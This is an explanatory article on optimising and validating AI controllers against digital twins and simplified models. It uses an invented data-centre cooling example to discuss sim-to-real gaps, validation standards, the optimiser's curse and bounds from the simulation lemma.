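# Digital twins and the real environment: optimising and testing AI systems against simplified models

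## What it means to optimise an AI system against a model

Developers often train an AI system outside the environment where it will work. The owners of a power station will not let an untrained controller learn by trial and error on live equipment, and a robot that learns to walk by falling over may break before it has learned much. So developers build a model, a simplified representation of an environment that predicts what happens there, and train the system in it. This works to the extent that what succeeds in the model also succeeds outside it, and no model reproduces its subject completely.

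(The word has a second sense in AI, where a "language model" is the trained system itself. "AI system" is the safer name for that, and it leaves "model" free for the representation of an environment.)

### A cooling controller

An invented data centre, with made-up figures, can illustrate the terms. A data centre is a building full of servers, which give off heat. Chillers cool water, pumps push it through coils, and fans blow air over the coils towards the server inlets. Every 15 minutes an AI controller sets the temperature of the chilled water. Warmer water saves electricity because the chillers do less work, but it also makes the inlet air warmer, and that air must stay below 27 °C. The owner wants to use as little energy as possible within this limit.

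The controller needs a policy, which is the rule an AI system uses to choose an action based on what it observes. This controller observes the server load, the weather and the current inlet temperatures, then chooses a water temperature. A crude policy would be "18 °C on cool nights, 12 °C otherwise", though a more typical one would be a neural network with a million adjustable numbers. Optimisation is the search for the policy with the best score. For a neural network, this usually means changing those numbers in small steps that raise the score.

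A policy π earns a score *M*(π) in the model and a score *R*(π) in the deployment environment, the real setting of equipment, software and people in which the system acts. Training searches for the policy with the highest *M*(π), but the owner cares about *R*(π). The difference between the two scores is the sim-to-real gap.

Suppose a policy cuts cooling energy by 12% in the model and by 9% in the building. The owner is probably still pleased with the saving. But if the hottest inlet reaches 26.2 °C in the model and 27.4 °C in the building, a difference of only 1.2 degrees means that the policy has broken the limit. Such gaps don't always lead the optimiser to choose badly. If the model overstates every policy's saving by the same three percentage points, the best policy in the model is still the best in the building. Model exploitation occurs when the model's errors favour some policies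 over others and the optimiser picks a worse policy as a result.

The owner could avoid all this by training the controller in the building. But there it would make only 96 decisions a day, about 35,000 a year, and the early ones would be terrible. A model that simulates a year in ten minutes gives the controller 288 years of practice in a weekend, and its mistakes don't overheat any real servers.

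### How a digital twin differs from a simulation

A digital twin is a model of one particular system or place, kept up to date with data from it. An engineer could instead write an ordinary simulation of the data centre from the architect's drawings and never update it. The US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) gives a fuller definition, adapted from one by the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Under this definition, a twin mimics the structure, context and behaviour of a natural, engineered or social system, is updated over time with data from its physical counterpart, can make predictions beyond the existing data, and informs decisions that have value.

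The committee puts most weight on the two-way exchange between the physical system and its model. Measurements from the physical system update the model, and the model's output then changes the physical system. This loop may be fast, as in the control of a wind farm, or slow, as when engineers update an aircraft engine's twin after a flight and then use it to plan the engine's maintenance. A person may decide what to change, or the software may act alone.

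Zech and David (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling & Simulation in Digital Twins*, use an existing classification based on how data move between the physical system and its virtual counterpart. If people transfer the data by hand, the counterpart is a "digital model". If data flow automatically from the physical system and nothing returns, it is a "digital shadow". It is a "digital twin" only if data flow automatically both ways. By that standard, many products sold as twins are probably shadows. While the cooling controller trains, it acts on a copy of the twin and changes nothing in the building. Unlike a plain simulation, the twin uses recent measurements to shape the model before training and the results of the controller's real decisions to correct it afterwards.

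Engineers write some models by hand, from equations for heat and flow. A machine-learning program can also infer a model from measurements, and AI researchers call a learned model of an environment a world model. A twin can contain both kinds. Zech and David describe a port structure's twin, whose detailed physics model was too slow for live use. Its developers used that model to simulate various loads, trained a neural network on the results, and used the network for real-time predictions. The port's engineers therefore consult a network that approximates the physics model, which itself approximates the structure.

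### Why the model has less detail than the world

Some early descriptions of digital twins were very ambitious. In one from 2014, quoted by the National Academies, the twin fully describes a manufactured product, from the atomic level to its overall shape, so that anything an inspector could learn from the product could also be learned from the twin. The National Academies committee settled for a twin with enough detail for the decision at hand. In *The philosophical foundations of digital twinning*, Wagg, Burr and colleagues (2025) are wary of the hint, common among vendors, that twins will somehow escape the limits of every other kind of model. They ask, "But how exactly might that happen?", and nobody seems to have a good answer.

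Computation is one of those limits. The atmosphere varies over distances from millimetres to tens of thousands of kilometres. Weather and climate models calculate its behaviour explicitly only down to some cutoff, and use rough formulas for everything smaller. The National Academies note that the available computing power, rather than any scientific reason, often determines this cutoff. A finer grid also brings in new behaviour that modellers have to get right, because turbulence in atmospheric models is largely two-dimensional at scales above 10 km and largely three-dimensional below.

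Optimisation makes the shortage worse because it needs so many runs. If a detailed airflow calculation for the data centre took an hour for each 15-minute step, simulating one year would take four years. The engineers would have to use a coarser twin, perhaps one that averages the air temperature along each row of servers and so cannot represent a single hot server at the end of a row.

There may also be too little data to support a more detailed model. More detail means more parameters to estimate, and the committee notes that including small-scale processes in biological models leaves a large number of unknowns. Old records may not help, because they cover only the conditions the system has been run under. If the operators kept the water at 12 °C for five years, their logs will contain very little data on what happens at 18 °C. The statistician George Box made the general point in 1966,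 in a line collected on the University of St Andrews' *George Box*. He said that finding out how a system responds to interference requires interfering with it, because passive observation will not show this.

A model can also differ from the real environment because the modeller doesn't know everything that matters. Modellers divide a system into parts and simplify or ignore some of the physics, as Wagg and colleagues describe, and the resulting models struggle with behaviour that arises only when the parts interact. People also affect the system, for example when a technician props a door open or a customer installs software that moves work between servers whenever one gets hot. The environment always extends past the modeller's boundary, and may even include the computer that runs the twin. If that computer sits in the same hall as the servers and heats the air, a complete model of the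 hall would need to contain a complete model of itself.

Lee (2015) writes in *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* that any definitive statement that a system is safe, stable or reliable is arguably a statement about a model of that system. After training, "the inlets stay below 27 °C" is a fact about the twin, and showing that it also holds for the building takes separate evidence.

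### What George Box wrote

Statisticians were debating how far to rely on simplified models long before anyone sold digital twins. The best-known line from that debate is Box's "all models are wrong, but some are useful." Box took several years to arrive at that wording, and the texts around it are more practical than the line itself.

Box (1976), in the *Aspects of scientific method* section of *Science and Statistics*, used only the first half of the saying, that all models are wrong, and drew two pieces of advice from it. Scientists should look for an economical description, because no amount of elaboration will produce a correct model. They should also watch for errors that are "importantly wrong" rather than worry about minor ones. Box gave the example that nature contains no exact straight line and no exact normal distribution (the bell curve), yet a statistician who assumes both can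 often get results that match the real world well enough.

Box inferred that nobody can know whether a statistical technique is useful without using it. He added drily that one could instead redefine a word such as "decision" so that mathematical solutions with no necessary bearing on reality count as optimal. A team that calls its controller optimal after running it only in a digital twin comes close to doing the same.

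The full sentence "All models are wrong but some are useful" first appeared as a section heading in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building* (Box, 1979), a paper read at a US Army workshop in April 1978. The paper also showed why elaborating a model has no natural end. Suppose an analyst assumes that the errors in some data follow a normal distribution. A critic replies that extreme errors may be more common than that. The analyst allows for them, and the critic suggests that the distribution is lopsided, or that each error depends on earlier errors. The critic can then question the form of the equation and the choice of inputs. Each repair adds parameters to estimate, and the critic can always find another assumption to question.

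Box contrasted this with the ideal gas law, *PV* = *RT*, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The law is not exactly true of any real gas, but it is often a good approximation, and its form comes from a physical view of how molecules behave. Such a model is never the whole truth, so Box preferred to ask whether it is illuminating and useful. The same paper recommends adding the few complications that experience has shown to matter, then studying the differences between model and data for signs of what is still missing.

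The textbook that Box wrote with Norman Draper, *Empirical Model-Building and Response Surfaces* (1987), contains two versions of his remark that all models are wrong but some are useful. In SAS's *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?*, Rick Wicklin, a statistician at the software company, traced the famous version to page 424 of the textbook but could not find the other, which circulates widely online. *Box, George E. P*, an entry on the quotations site WIST, places the other version on page 74, where the practical question about models is "how wrong do they have to be to not be useful".

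This less famous wording is better for an engineer because a measurement can settle it. In the twin, the cooling policy peaked at 26.2 °C against a limit of 27 °C, so the decision to use it was sound only if the twin underestimated the hottest inlet temperature by less than 0.8 degrees. The twin underestimated it by 1.2 degrees, so the decision was a mistake. An error of three degrees in the loading bay's air temperature would not have mattered. The same question applies to a test of an AI system, which is also a simplified stand-in.

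### David Cox's objection

In *Model Uncertainty, Data Mining and Statistical Inference*, Chatfield (1995) complained that the usual methods for estimating a model's parameters take the model's form as known, and so assume a "true" model that many people regard as a fiction. The British statistician David Cox replied in a published comment that it does not seem helpful just to say that all models are wrong, because the word "model" already implies simplification and idealisation. In his view, nobody sensible thought that a few formulas could describe a complicated system exactly, and a model should capture the important stable aspects of its subject.

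Box would probably have agreed with the objection, but it changes what a reviewer should ask for. A critic has to name something important that the twin leaves out or gets wrong, rather than just say that it leaves things out. The builder has to say beforehand which aspects count as important. Leaving something out can even be useful. *What's so special about empirical adequacy?*, a philosophy paper, describes Catherine Elgin's view that some idealised models give more understanding than accurate ones, because added detail hides the features people want to see.

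Cox's word "stable" matters at least as much as "important" when an optimiser will use the model. Heat is conserved at any water temperature, but a correlation between the weather and the inlet temperatures, fitted to five years of logs, may reflect how the operators ran the plant in those years. That correlation can vanish once a controller replaces them.

*Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling* (2026) goes further than Cox and reverses the slogan, arguing that most models are correct and that this is why they are useful. It reasons that a model in serious use has already been checked against data and by other analysts, and so must be largely true of its subject, though not necessarily complete. That seems fair for the uses people have already tried. The argument is much less reassuring when an optimiser uses the model, because the optimiser may well steer it into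 conditions that no analyst has compared with data.

### Verification and validation

Engineers verify a model or system by checking that it is built as specified, and they validate it by checking that it is good enough for its intended use in the real environment.

The cooling twin could pass verification and fail validation. Its specification states that all the air from the cooling units goes straight to the server inlets. Testers confirm that the code implements this, that no heat appears from nowhere or disappears, and that the results agree with hand calculations to a hundredth of a degree, so the twin passes verification. Then they put thermometers in the hall. Some hot exhaust air is flowing over the tops of the racks and back into the inlets, and the hottest inlet is 1.2 degrees warmer than the twin predicts. The twin fails validation for choosing water temperatures under a 27 °C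 limit, though it might still be accurate enough for estimating next month's electricity bill. More testing of the code would not have found the fault, because the code does what the specification requires.

A validation result can also become outdated as equipment ages, operators replace sensors, and people start to use the twin for decisions its builders didn't anticipate. The National Academies therefore want verification and validation to continue for as long as a twin is in use.

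## Deciding what the model must get right

A team can't validate a twin for its intended use until it has written that use down. It should define "useful" as a requirement that a measurement could show the twin has missed, and do so before building or testing anything. A team that waits for the results can easily persuade itself that an error of 1.2 degrees was acceptable all along.

Such a requirement specifies the decision the model will support and the conditions in which that decision applies. It also lists the quantities that matter, with a tolerance for each and the consequences of exceeding it.

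### A requirement for the cooling twin

In the invented data centre, the team must decide whether to let a trained controller set the water temperature between 10 and 18 °C. The controller must cope with outdoor temperatures from −10 to 38 °C, servers running at 30% to 95% of full load, and one chiller out of service. If two chillers fail, an older safety system takes over, so the twin need not predict what happens then. The team produces this table, again with made-up figures.

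| Quantity | Largest acceptable error in the twin | Cost of a larger error |
|---|---|---|
| Hottest inlet temperature | 0.5 °C too low, or 1.5 °C too high | Too low: servers overheat, at $200,000 per incident. Too high: needlessly cold water, at more than $60,000 a year |
| Energy saving from the controller | 7 percentage points too high | The controller costs more than it saves |
| Difference in saving between two policies | 1 percentage point | The team may install the worse policy, losing $20,000 a year per point |
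| Time the inlets take to respond to a change in water temperature | 5 minutes | The controller reacts too late to a jump in server load |
| Air temperature in the loading bay | Any | None |

The team will reject any policy that takes an inlet above 26.2 °C in the twin, which leaves a margin of 0.8 degrees. The thermometers used to check the twin can be wrong by 0.3 degrees, so the twin's temperatures must be no more than 0.5 degrees below the thermometer readings.

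A twin that reads too high only wastes electricity. If each degree of colder water adds 2% to a cooling bill of $2 million a year, an error of 1.5 degrees costs about $60,000 a year, which the owner can tolerate. Averaging the errors would hide the difference between reading too high and reading too low, because a twin that reads one degree too low on hot afternoons and one degree too high at night could have an average error of zero and still let the servers overheat.

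The two rows on energy show that the tolerance depends on the decision. The controller costs $100,000 a year to run, or 5% of the bill. If the twin predicts a saving of 12%, installing the controller is still justified if that figure is up to seven points too high. But if the twin predicts savings of 12% for one policy and 11% for another, an error of just over one point in the difference is enough to reverse the choice between them.

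By writing down the conditions, the team can also find out before training anything that it needs new measurements. For example, the controller may raise the water to 18 °C, a temperature the operators' logs barely cover.

### How much evidence to ask for

The team must also decide how much evidence it needs to show that the twin meets a tolerance. Medical-device engineers can base this decision on risk by using V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The manufacturer first states the question it wants to answer and the model's "context of use", meaning the exact part the model will play in answering it. It then judges how much the answer will depend on the model compared with other evidence, and how much harm a wrong answer could do. The standard calls the combination of these two factors model risk. The higher the model risk, the more and better evidence the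 manufacturer must collect.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has adopted this reasoning for the companies it regulates. In *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), it recommends a "risk-informed" assessment, and it recognises V&V 40 as a standard that companies can use for this.

Suppose a company makes a stent, a mesh tube that holds an artery open, in twelve sizes. It might use a computer model only to find the size most likely to crack, then flex real stents of that size in a machine until they break. The model has some influence on the safety decision, but the physical tests supply most of the evidence. If the company skips those tests and submits only simulated stresses, the decision depends almost entirely on the model. A cracked stent would do the same harm in either case, so the model's greater influence alone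 justifies asking for more evidence that it is accurate.

The cooling twin has great influence if the controller goes straight from the twin into the hall, and less if operators first watch the controller for a month and can overrule it. An afternoon of overheating does less harm in a hall that renders cartoons than in one that holds hospital records. If the hall renders cartoons and operators are watching, comparing the twin with last year's logs may be enough. If it holds hospital records and nobody is watching, the team should run the water at 14, 16 and 18 °C in both hot and cold weather and compare the temperature at every inlet with the twin's prediction. Having a person check the controller's decisions reduces the risk only if that person has the time and information to catch a bad one, so a promise to check is not enough reason to rate the twin's influence as lower.

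NASA uses a similar approach. Under its *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, March 2024), each project defines its own acceptance criteria, but a NASA technical authority has to approve them, which makes it harder for a team to set itself an easy test. According to Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, a vendor's glossary page, the standard has 43 mandatory requirements and grades evidence from level 0, which is insufficient, to level 4. Level 4 for validation requires all of a model's outputs to compare well with data from the real system across its full range of operation. A cooling twin with logs from only one water temperature could not reach level 4, even if it matched those logs closely.

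These standards were developed for models that engineers write from physics, and they fit learned models less well. The FDA guidance does not cover standalone machine-learning models, as MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions* points out. NASA (2025) added guidance on AI models and an appendix on use statements when it revised the handbook that accompanies its standard. The principle of asking for more evidence as influence and harm increase applies however the model was built. But a team with a learned world model can't check the model's equations one by one, so it will have to work out for itself what counts as good evidence.

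### Adequacy for purpose

The philosopher of science Wendy Parker, who has written mainly about climate models, reached a compatible view. In *Model Evaluation* (2020), she argues that scientists should test whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. Adequacy depends partly on how accurately the model represents its target, but the model must also suit its users, the method they apply it with and the circumstances in which they work.

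Whether a digital twin of a cooling system is adequate depends on what it is used for and who or what uses it. A detailed airflow calculation is too slow for training a controller, however accurate it is, but it might be ideal for investigating why a particular server overheated. An engineer can safely use a fast twin that always predicts temperatures about one degree too low if they know to add a degree, but an optimiser that takes the same output at face value will break the temperature limit.

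Parker's account also limits what a good track record can establish. Five years of accurate predictions at 12 °C are direct evidence that the twin is adequate for predictions at 12 °C. Extending the claim to 18 °C requires a further argument, for instance that the twin has the right heat transfer equations and that they hold at both temperatures. That argument is probably good for predicting heat transfer but poor for predicting how the technicians will behave in a warmer hall.

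Committing to a table like the one above before seeing the results largely prevents a team from choosing a purpose to suit its model. Almost any model is arguably adequate for something, so a team that chose the purpose afterwards could always find one that fits.

### Four ways for a model to match its environment

The team can also specify mathematically what kind of match it needs. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) compares four criteria for simulators used to train AI systems.

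The most demanding criterion is trajectory closeness. A trajectory is a complete history of situations and actions, such as every temperature and every controller setting over a day. The twin meets this criterion if, for every policy, it produces each kind of history about as often as the building would. Any score calculated from a history is then also right, even one nobody has thought of yet. Dann and colleagues equate this criterion with the ideal of a digital twin that an observer could not tell from the real thing, and consider it infeasible for large or continuous environments.

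One-step matching tests whether the twin correctly predicts the result of a single action. For example, if the inlets are at 24 °C, the servers are at 70% load, and the controller raises the water to 16 °C, the twin should predict the right range of temperatures 15 minutes later, with the right probabilities. It has to pass this test only in situations that the relevant policies reach.

Policy-value matching ignores the details and compares scores. For every policy π under consideration, the score in the model and the score in the real environment may differ by at most some small amount ε:

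|*M*(π) − *R*(π)| ≤ ε

The least demanding criterion compares only the best score achievable in the model with the best score achievable in reality. Different policies may achieve these two scores.

Each criterion implies the next. If the twin gets whole histories right, it also gets right the single steps that make them up. If it gets the steps right in every situation a policy reaches, it gets that policy's score right. And if every policy's score in the twin is within ε of its score in the real environment, the best score in the twin is also within ε of the best score in the real environment. The reverse implications generally fail. The main exception is the reverse of the first, because a twin that gets single steps right in every possible situation also gets whole histories right. These two criteria differ when developers check the steps only in situations that a few policies reach.

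Matching the best score is not enough for choosing a policy. Suppose policy A would save 9% in the building and policy B would save 3%, but the twin swaps the two figures. The best saving is 9% in both the twin and the building, yet the twin recommends B. Dann and colleagues make the same point about a choice between several gambles, where a model can match the value of the best gamble and be wildly wrong about all the others. If conditions then change so that another gamble becomes the best, the model offers no guidance.

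At the other extreme, a model can waste capacity on details that don't matter. Dann and colleagues imagine an environment with a television playing static in the background. A simulator without the television fails trajectory closeness badly because it never reproduces the flickering. Yet every policy earns the same score with or without the static, so the simpler simulator meets the policy-value criterion perfectly. A developer who rewards a world model for predicting everything it observes may end up with a large neural network that uses much of its capacity to predict static.

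Leaving out details that don't affect the score has a drawback, because the score may change. If the data centre's owner adds a humidity limit next year, a twin that doesn't model humidity will become inadequate. A twin that closely matched the real system's trajectory, including humidity, would still be adequate.

For practical work, Dann and colleagues recommend a compromise in which the developer measures the model's error on single steps, gives more weight to situations that the policies of interest visit, and chooses an error measure that reflects the effect on the score. They also suggest testing the model on policies that were not used to train it and reporting the largest gap between predicted and real scores. Their own method trains the simulator against an adversarial policy that searches for the simulator's worst errors.

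Policy-value matching is weak on safety limits, though, because the value of a policy is an average over everything that might happen. A twin could predict average energy use and average temperature well while missing the one hour in August when an inlet reaches 27.4 °C. The team can include a large penalty for overheating in the score, but a separate tolerance for the hottest inlet, like the one in the table, is easier to check.

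### Accurate models that train poor policies

Developers usually train a learned world model to predict the next step well on average across their data. They then use it to choose actions, hoping that better predictions mean better decisions. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the gap between these two goals in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* and measured it on two simulated tasks. In one, a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. In the other, it makes a two-legged figure, the half-cheetah, run.

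Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of the cart and 2,400 of the half-cheetah. They measured each model's predictive accuracy by the likelihood it gave to recorded next steps, then measured the reward that a controller earned when it planned with that model. Accuracy and reward rose together to some extent when the recordings came only from expert performances. There was no clear relationship on recordings that covered the whole range of possible situations, which suggests that reward depends on more than predictive accuracy.

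They also tried to build a model that predicted accurately but led to low reward. They started with a model of the cart that gave a reward of 176 when used for planning. They then used a search program to adjust its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to make the reward as low as possible without reducing the likelihood, a measure of how well the model fits the data. The reward fell to 98, and the likelihood improved slightly. The old and new models led to similar plans except around one moment, when a small change in the model altered the outcome considerably.

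A sabotaged model does not show how often this happens by accident, but the 3,400 ordinary models suggest that it isn't rare. Lambert and colleagues tried giving more weight to accuracy near the best known course of action, much as Dann and colleagues later recommended. This helped when there was little data. But developers don't usually know the best course of action in advance, and models whose training focused too narrowly on it did worse, because the controller strayed into situations the model had not learned to predict.

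These were toy problems, and the "real environment" was itself a simulator. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in models of people. They compared eight models of motorway drivers and six models of a person handing over an object. Some followed hand-written rules and others learned from recordings of real people. Two of the driver models accelerated and swerved at random. They trained robot policies against each model separately, then tested every policy against new models fitted to different recordings.

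Jiang and colleagues tested whether common measures of realism could identify which model of human behaviour would make the best training partner. They scored each measure by its regret, which is 0 if the measure picks the model that produced the best policies and 1 if it picks the worst. One measure, which compared the models' speeds, accelerations and similar features with those of real people and averaged the results, had a regret of 0.00 for motorway driving and 1.00 for handovers with a robot hand. The Fréchet distance, a standard way to compare generated data with real data, picked the worst handover model in all 14 configurations they tried.

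Even the success on the motorway looks odd in detail. The driver model with the best average match, which therefore ranked first on this measure, had a crash rate of 63%. The random drivers also matched real people better on this measure than the rule-based drivers did, although the rule-based drivers almost never crashed. Evidently a simulated driver can have realistic speeds and distances overall and still drive unlike any real person.

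Training with the same driver model used in the test was not always best either. The policy trained with one rule-based driver earned an average reward of 26.9 when tested with that driver, and policies trained with five of the other models did better in the same test. Jiang and colleagues suspect that difficult traffic is useful for training as long as it has some structure, since training with wholly random drivers produced poor policies.

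A different policy might well rank first in real motorway traffic. Jiang and colleagues tested the policies only against simulated drivers, and the overall score gave every driver equal weight, including the random ones. That favours policies that can cope with random behaviour. The comparison with the single rule-based driver avoids the weighting problem because it doesn't average over the others.

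A team should therefore state whether it will use a model to train a policy or to judge one. A driver model that crashes constantly may give a robot car excellent practice, but the team should not use it to estimate how often the car will crash on a real motorway. The tolerances in the cooling table are for a twin used to judge policies. If the team also wants a rougher or harsher twin for training, it can choose that twin by how good the resulting policies are, and check those policies in the twin that meets the tolerances.

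### From requirements to a test plan

Organisations often group these checks under the name TEVV, for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to define these terms for AI systems. Its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a future standard, uses evaluation as the general term. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals, and testing is one method of evaluation, which follows a strictly specified and repeatable procedure. Interviewing the operators about the controller would count as evaluation but not as testing.

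In the outline, an organisation starts from its objectives, derives requirements from them, and then chooses evaluation activities within the limits of budget and technology. Any of these steps can go wrong. NIST gives the example of an organisation that wants a secure system but examines only the AI model, so its findings leave out the surrounding infrastructure. The cooling team would make a similar mistake if it tested "don't overheat the servers" by checking only the average inlet temperature.

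The outline also implies a division of labour between vendor and owner. A vendor can verify that a twin meets its specification, but validating the twin requires knowing its particular use and the organisation that will rely on it. The data centre's owner has to supply at least the right-hand column of the table, because no vendor knows what an hour of downtime costs there.

NIST took comments on the outline of its TEVV document until September 2025. In July 2026 it still listed the document as a draft outline, although a companion document on AI documentation had reached its first public draft.

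NIST has moved faster on a separate project, releasing *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), numbered NIST AI 200-2, as an initial public draft in August 2026. The comment period closed on 6 October, and the framework was still a draft in early December. It provides a method for designing an assessment, not a fixed list of tests that every AI system must pass. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names its four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure", and "synthesize and interrogate".

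For the cooling controller, the team would first state the objective, to save energy without overheating the servers, and organise the evaluation around it. It would then define what to measure and construct the assessment. NIST calls the parts of an assessment Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks related to whatever the organisation wants to measure. A trial on a hot afternoon might be an Event, with thermometers among the Tools and the hottest inlet temperature as a Block. The team would then run the trials, record the results and interpret them for the decision at hand, including what remains uncertain.

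That last stage is easy to skip once there is a passing score to show management. Marks, who has spent years on technology risk assessments, warns that completing an assessment can become more important than learning from it. He would ask what the team was trying to find out and what it didn't test. The 2025 outline likewise calls for a record of what evaluators could and could not measure, how uncertain the results are, and how far they might change as the environment does. Whoever monitors the controller after deployment can then compare what they observe with that record.

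(Readers who look for these documents may have trouble with the vocabulary. NIST's web pages have used "super intelligence", or SI, for AI since autumn 2026. NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation* even traces the agency's work on SI back to fingerprint-matching systems in the late 1960s.)

Some requirements will be untestable in practice. The cooling team wants the controller to cope with a missing chiller at 38 °C, but the site may get that hot on two days a year, and no owner will switch off a chiller on one of them for an experiment. The team can look for indirect evidence, such as trials with a missing chiller at 30 °C and a physical argument for extending the results to 38 °C. It can also narrow the intended use, so that the controller hands over to the old safety system whenever the outside temperature passes 33 °C. The owner then loses a little of the energy saving, but the twin no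 longer has to be accurate above that temperature.

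## How optimisation turns model error into failure

Suppose the cooling twin's predictions of energy savings are right on average, because its overestimates cancel out its underestimates. The team uses an optimiser to find the best policy, installs it, and finds that the building saves far less than the twin predicted. This can happen even if nothing in the building has changed. The average error is the error to expect from a policy picked at random, but the optimiser picks the policy with the highest predicted saving, and that prediction may be high because the twin overestimates the saving.

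### The optimiser's curse

In the mildest case, the twin's errors are random. The team tries 100 controller settings in the twin, and each would actually save 10%, though the team doesn't know this. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so about two thirds of the predictions fall between 7% and 13%. The team installs the setting with the highest prediction.

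The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking setting appears to save about 10 + 2.5 × 3 = 17.5% but actually saves 10%. If the team tries 10,000 settings, the highest prediction is about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the winner appears to save about 21.6% but still saves only 10%.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper for decision analysts, who rank projects by estimated value. Each estimate may be unbiased, but the estimate for the chosen project will be too high on average, because the highest estimate tends to include a large positive error.

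The effect shrinks when the options really differ, since the best option then often wins on merit, but it shrinks slowly. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) considers three options and measures everything in standard deviations of the estimation error. If all three are equally good, the estimate for the chosen option is 0.85 too high on average. If their true values are spaced one unit apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time, but the estimate for the chosen option is still 0.54 too high on average. The original paper gave this last figure as 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation, which a reader later found.

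Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate using what the analyst knows about the options in general, by Bayesian methods. Suppose now that the settings' true savings vary around 10% with a standard deviation of 2 points, while the twin's errors still have a standard deviation of 3. The variances, which are the squares of these numbers, are 4 and 9. The predictions therefore have a variance of 13, of which real differences between settings contribute 4. On average, only 4/13 of a prediction's distance from 10% is real, so for a setting that appears to save 18%:

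expected true saving = 10 + (4/13) × (18 − 10) ≈ 12.5%

The search is still worth doing. The setting that looks best out of 100 such settings would appear to save about 19% but would actually save about 12.8% on average. A setting picked at random would save 10%, and the one that is actually best would save about 15%.

The team can estimate the variance of true savings by subtracting the variance of the errors from the variance of the predictions. A hierarchical Bayesian analysis does this more carefully, using the whole collection of options to adjust each one. *The Optimizer's Curse* used this approach, and so did an overlapping paper from the following year, which one of its writers recalls in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University. But the team has to get the 3-point error by comparing the twin with the building, because rerunning the twin won't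 reveal a fault that is present in every run.

The adjustment lowers high predictions without changing their order when all are equally reliable, but it can change the order when some are less reliable than others. Suppose one setting keeps the water near 12 °C, where the twin has five years of logs. It appears to save 14%, with a standard error of 1 point. Another setting keeps the water at 18 °C and appears to save 18%, with a standard error of 5 points. After adjustment, the expected savings are 13.2% for the cold setting and 11.1% for the warm one. An optimiser that uses the unadjusted predictions picks the warm one. In general, it will favour conditions where the twin has little data, because large errors produce the most extreme scores.

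### How small errors accumulate

The controller also makes decisions in sequence. The twin predicts the state of the hall 15 minutes ahead, then uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. Murphy (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that simulated histories tend to become less realistic the further they run from a situation seen in real data, because the model's errors compound.

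The simulation lemma limits how far a policy's score in the model can be from its real score. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in 2002 while studying how a learning system should explore. If the model is nearly right about every step, the two scores are close for every policy, but the possible gap grows roughly with the square of the number of steps the score covers.

Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, where 1 is the largest possible energy saving in that quarter of an hour. Training usually gives less weight to distant rewards by multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by γ<sup>*t*</sup>, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is called the effective horizon, *h*. If γ is 0.9, the effective horizon is 10 steps, and the highest possible score is also 10.

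The total variation distance, δ, measures the twin's error in a single step. It is the largest difference between an event's probability in the twin and its probability in the building, across all situations, actions and possible events at the next step. If δ is 0.01 and the chance of an inlet passing 26 °C in the next 15 minutes is 4% in the twin, the true chance is between 3% and 5%.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the original result, which in this notation is:

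|*M*(π) − *R*(π)| ≤ ε<sub>R</sub>/(1 − γ) + γδ/(1 − γ)²

Here ε<sub>R</sub> is the largest error in the reward for one step. It affects only that step, so the total error grows in proportion to the horizon, *h*. An error in predicting what happens next is more serious because it can affect later steps too. If the twin misses a chiller fault at step 3, its predictions may be wrong from step 4 onward. Such errors can occur at about *h* steps, and each can affect the reward for about *h* steps, so their total effect can grow with *h*².

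Lobel and Parr showed that the original bound is often far too pessimistic. It lets the probability that the twin has gone astray grow by δ at every step, so with δ at 0.01 that probability would reach 150% after 150 steps. They tracked how much the two sets of predictions still overlap, which after *t* steps is at least (1 − δ)<sup>*t*</sup>. If the rewards themselves are correct, this gives:

|*M*(π) − *R*(π)| ≤ *h* − *h*/(1 + (*h* − 1)δ)

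With an error of 0.01 per step, the two bounds compare as follows for the cooling controller.

| Effective horizon | Highest possible score | Original bound on the error | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps (1 hour) | 4 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 11 steps (2 hours 45 minutes) | 11 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 96 steps (1 day) | 96 | 91 | 47 |
| 672 steps (1 week) | 672 | 4,509 | 585 |

For a one-week horizon, the original bound is larger than the highest possible score, so it doesn't usefully limit the error. The newer bound is only slightly better, because it allows an error of up to 87% of that score.

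Lobel and Parr's bound is the tightest possible without further information, because they constructed a case that reaches it. In that case, a policy earns the full reward for ever in one environment, but in the other it has a small chance at each step of entering a state that gives no reward and has no way out. The equivalent in the data centre would be a chiller fault that the twin leaves out and nobody ever repairs. Real halls usually recover from disturbances. If the hall runs warm at noon and returns to normal by evening, the twin's error at noon has little effect on its predictions for the next day.

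Total variation distance is also a strict measure because it ignores how far apart two predictions are. If the hall always reaches 24.1 °C and the twin always predicts 24.0 °C, δ is 1, its worst possible value, even though the difference would not matter to any operator. Grouping temperatures into wider bands helps, except near the band edges. A team therefore cannot expect to get a δ for the formula directly from comparing measured and predicted temperatures.

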